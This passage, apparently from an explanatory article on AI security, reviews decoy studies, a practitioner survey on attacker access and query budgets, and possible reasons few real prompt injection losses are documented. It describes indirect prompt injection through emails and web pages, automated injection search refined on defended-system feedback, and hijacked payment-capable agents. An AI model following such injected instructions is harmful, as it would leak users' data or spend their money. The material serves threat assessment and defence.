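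Decoys show what people attempt, but not whether those attempts would succeed against a real company. The decoys that Elzer and colleagues built had no language model behind them and gave mostly canned answers, so anyone after harmful instructions would soon have given up. They also had no inbox to read or money to spend, so they offered nothing to someone planning an indirect prompt injection. Some of the traffic came from legitimate services that map the internet, which are hard to tell apart from attackers doing reconnaissance.

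### The access attackers have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023; published at USENIX Security 2024) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about what outsiders could see and change in their systems. It compared their answers with what researchers assume in six kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

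All six attacks were possible against some of the systems, but researchers tended to assume the attacker had too much access. White-box attacks with adversarial examples, the usual test for image defences, would have been possible against only 4.1% of the systems, and black-box attacks against 34.6%. Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries an outsider could send with the number that eleven published black-box attacks needed.

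| Queries | Published attacks needing this many | Practitioners who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 15.6% |
| No answer | | 19.1% |

Most of the attacks fall in the range that practitioners reported least often, apart from the 1.1%. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000. About 24% of practitioners allowed more than 1,000 queries, so all eight attacks in the middle row could have had enough queries on those systems.

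Grosse and colleagues' survey, which ran from April to July 2023, did not cover jailbreaks or prompt injection and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Its approach is still useful for language models. Someone trying to jailbreak a public chatbot can send prompts and read the replies, which was the most common kind of outside access in the survey (32.8%). Someone who emails a stranger's assistant is more like an attacker who can submit data but not see the output, which was possible in 7.4% of cases. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had more access than this, since their automated search revised each injection after seeing how the defended system responded. An attacker could get similar feedback by practising on their own subscription to the same product, if the victim's version behaves the same way.

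### Two explanations for the thin record

None of the web scans or decoy studies identifies anyone who lost money or data because of a prompt injection. One explanation is that attackers have easier options. Google argues that they weigh effort against reward, and that prompt injection used to be difficult and hijacked AI systems often failed to follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose that 10,000 agents visit a malicious page, 1% of them can make payments, and 1% of those follow the injected instructions. The attacker can then expect one payment. A fake login page that fools people may well bring in more, and it requires no knowledge of language models.

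The decoy results fit this explanation, since most of the serious attempts used ordinary software flaws or went after free computing power. The explanation also matches what Apruzzese and colleagues saw in the image era, when blurred logos were enough for phishing gangs. If it is right, this quiet period could end quickly, because agents are becoming more capable and more people are giving them access to money. Google expects prompt injection to grow in scale and sophistication for this reason.

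The other explanation is that few people are looking in the right places. Zenity Labs complains that researchers are "mainly observing ourselves", by testing systems they built in their own laboratories. The web scans cover the places easiest to search. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, so scanning it would miss an attack like EchoLeak, which would arrive in a private inbox. The victim might never notice a leak, and a company that did might not want to publicise it.

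The first explanation seems stronger for the open web. Khodayari and colleagues examined more than a billion addresses and found thousands of planted instructions, so they would probably have found crude theft attempts if these had been common in late 2025. The public evidence on email, shared documents and company chat is too sparse to favour either explanation. A decoy agent with a realistic inbox and a bank account could help settle this, because it would record injections that never appear on a public page. Zenity Labs has included agents among its decoys and promises further reports, but its first report doesn't say how often anyone tried to inject instructions into them.
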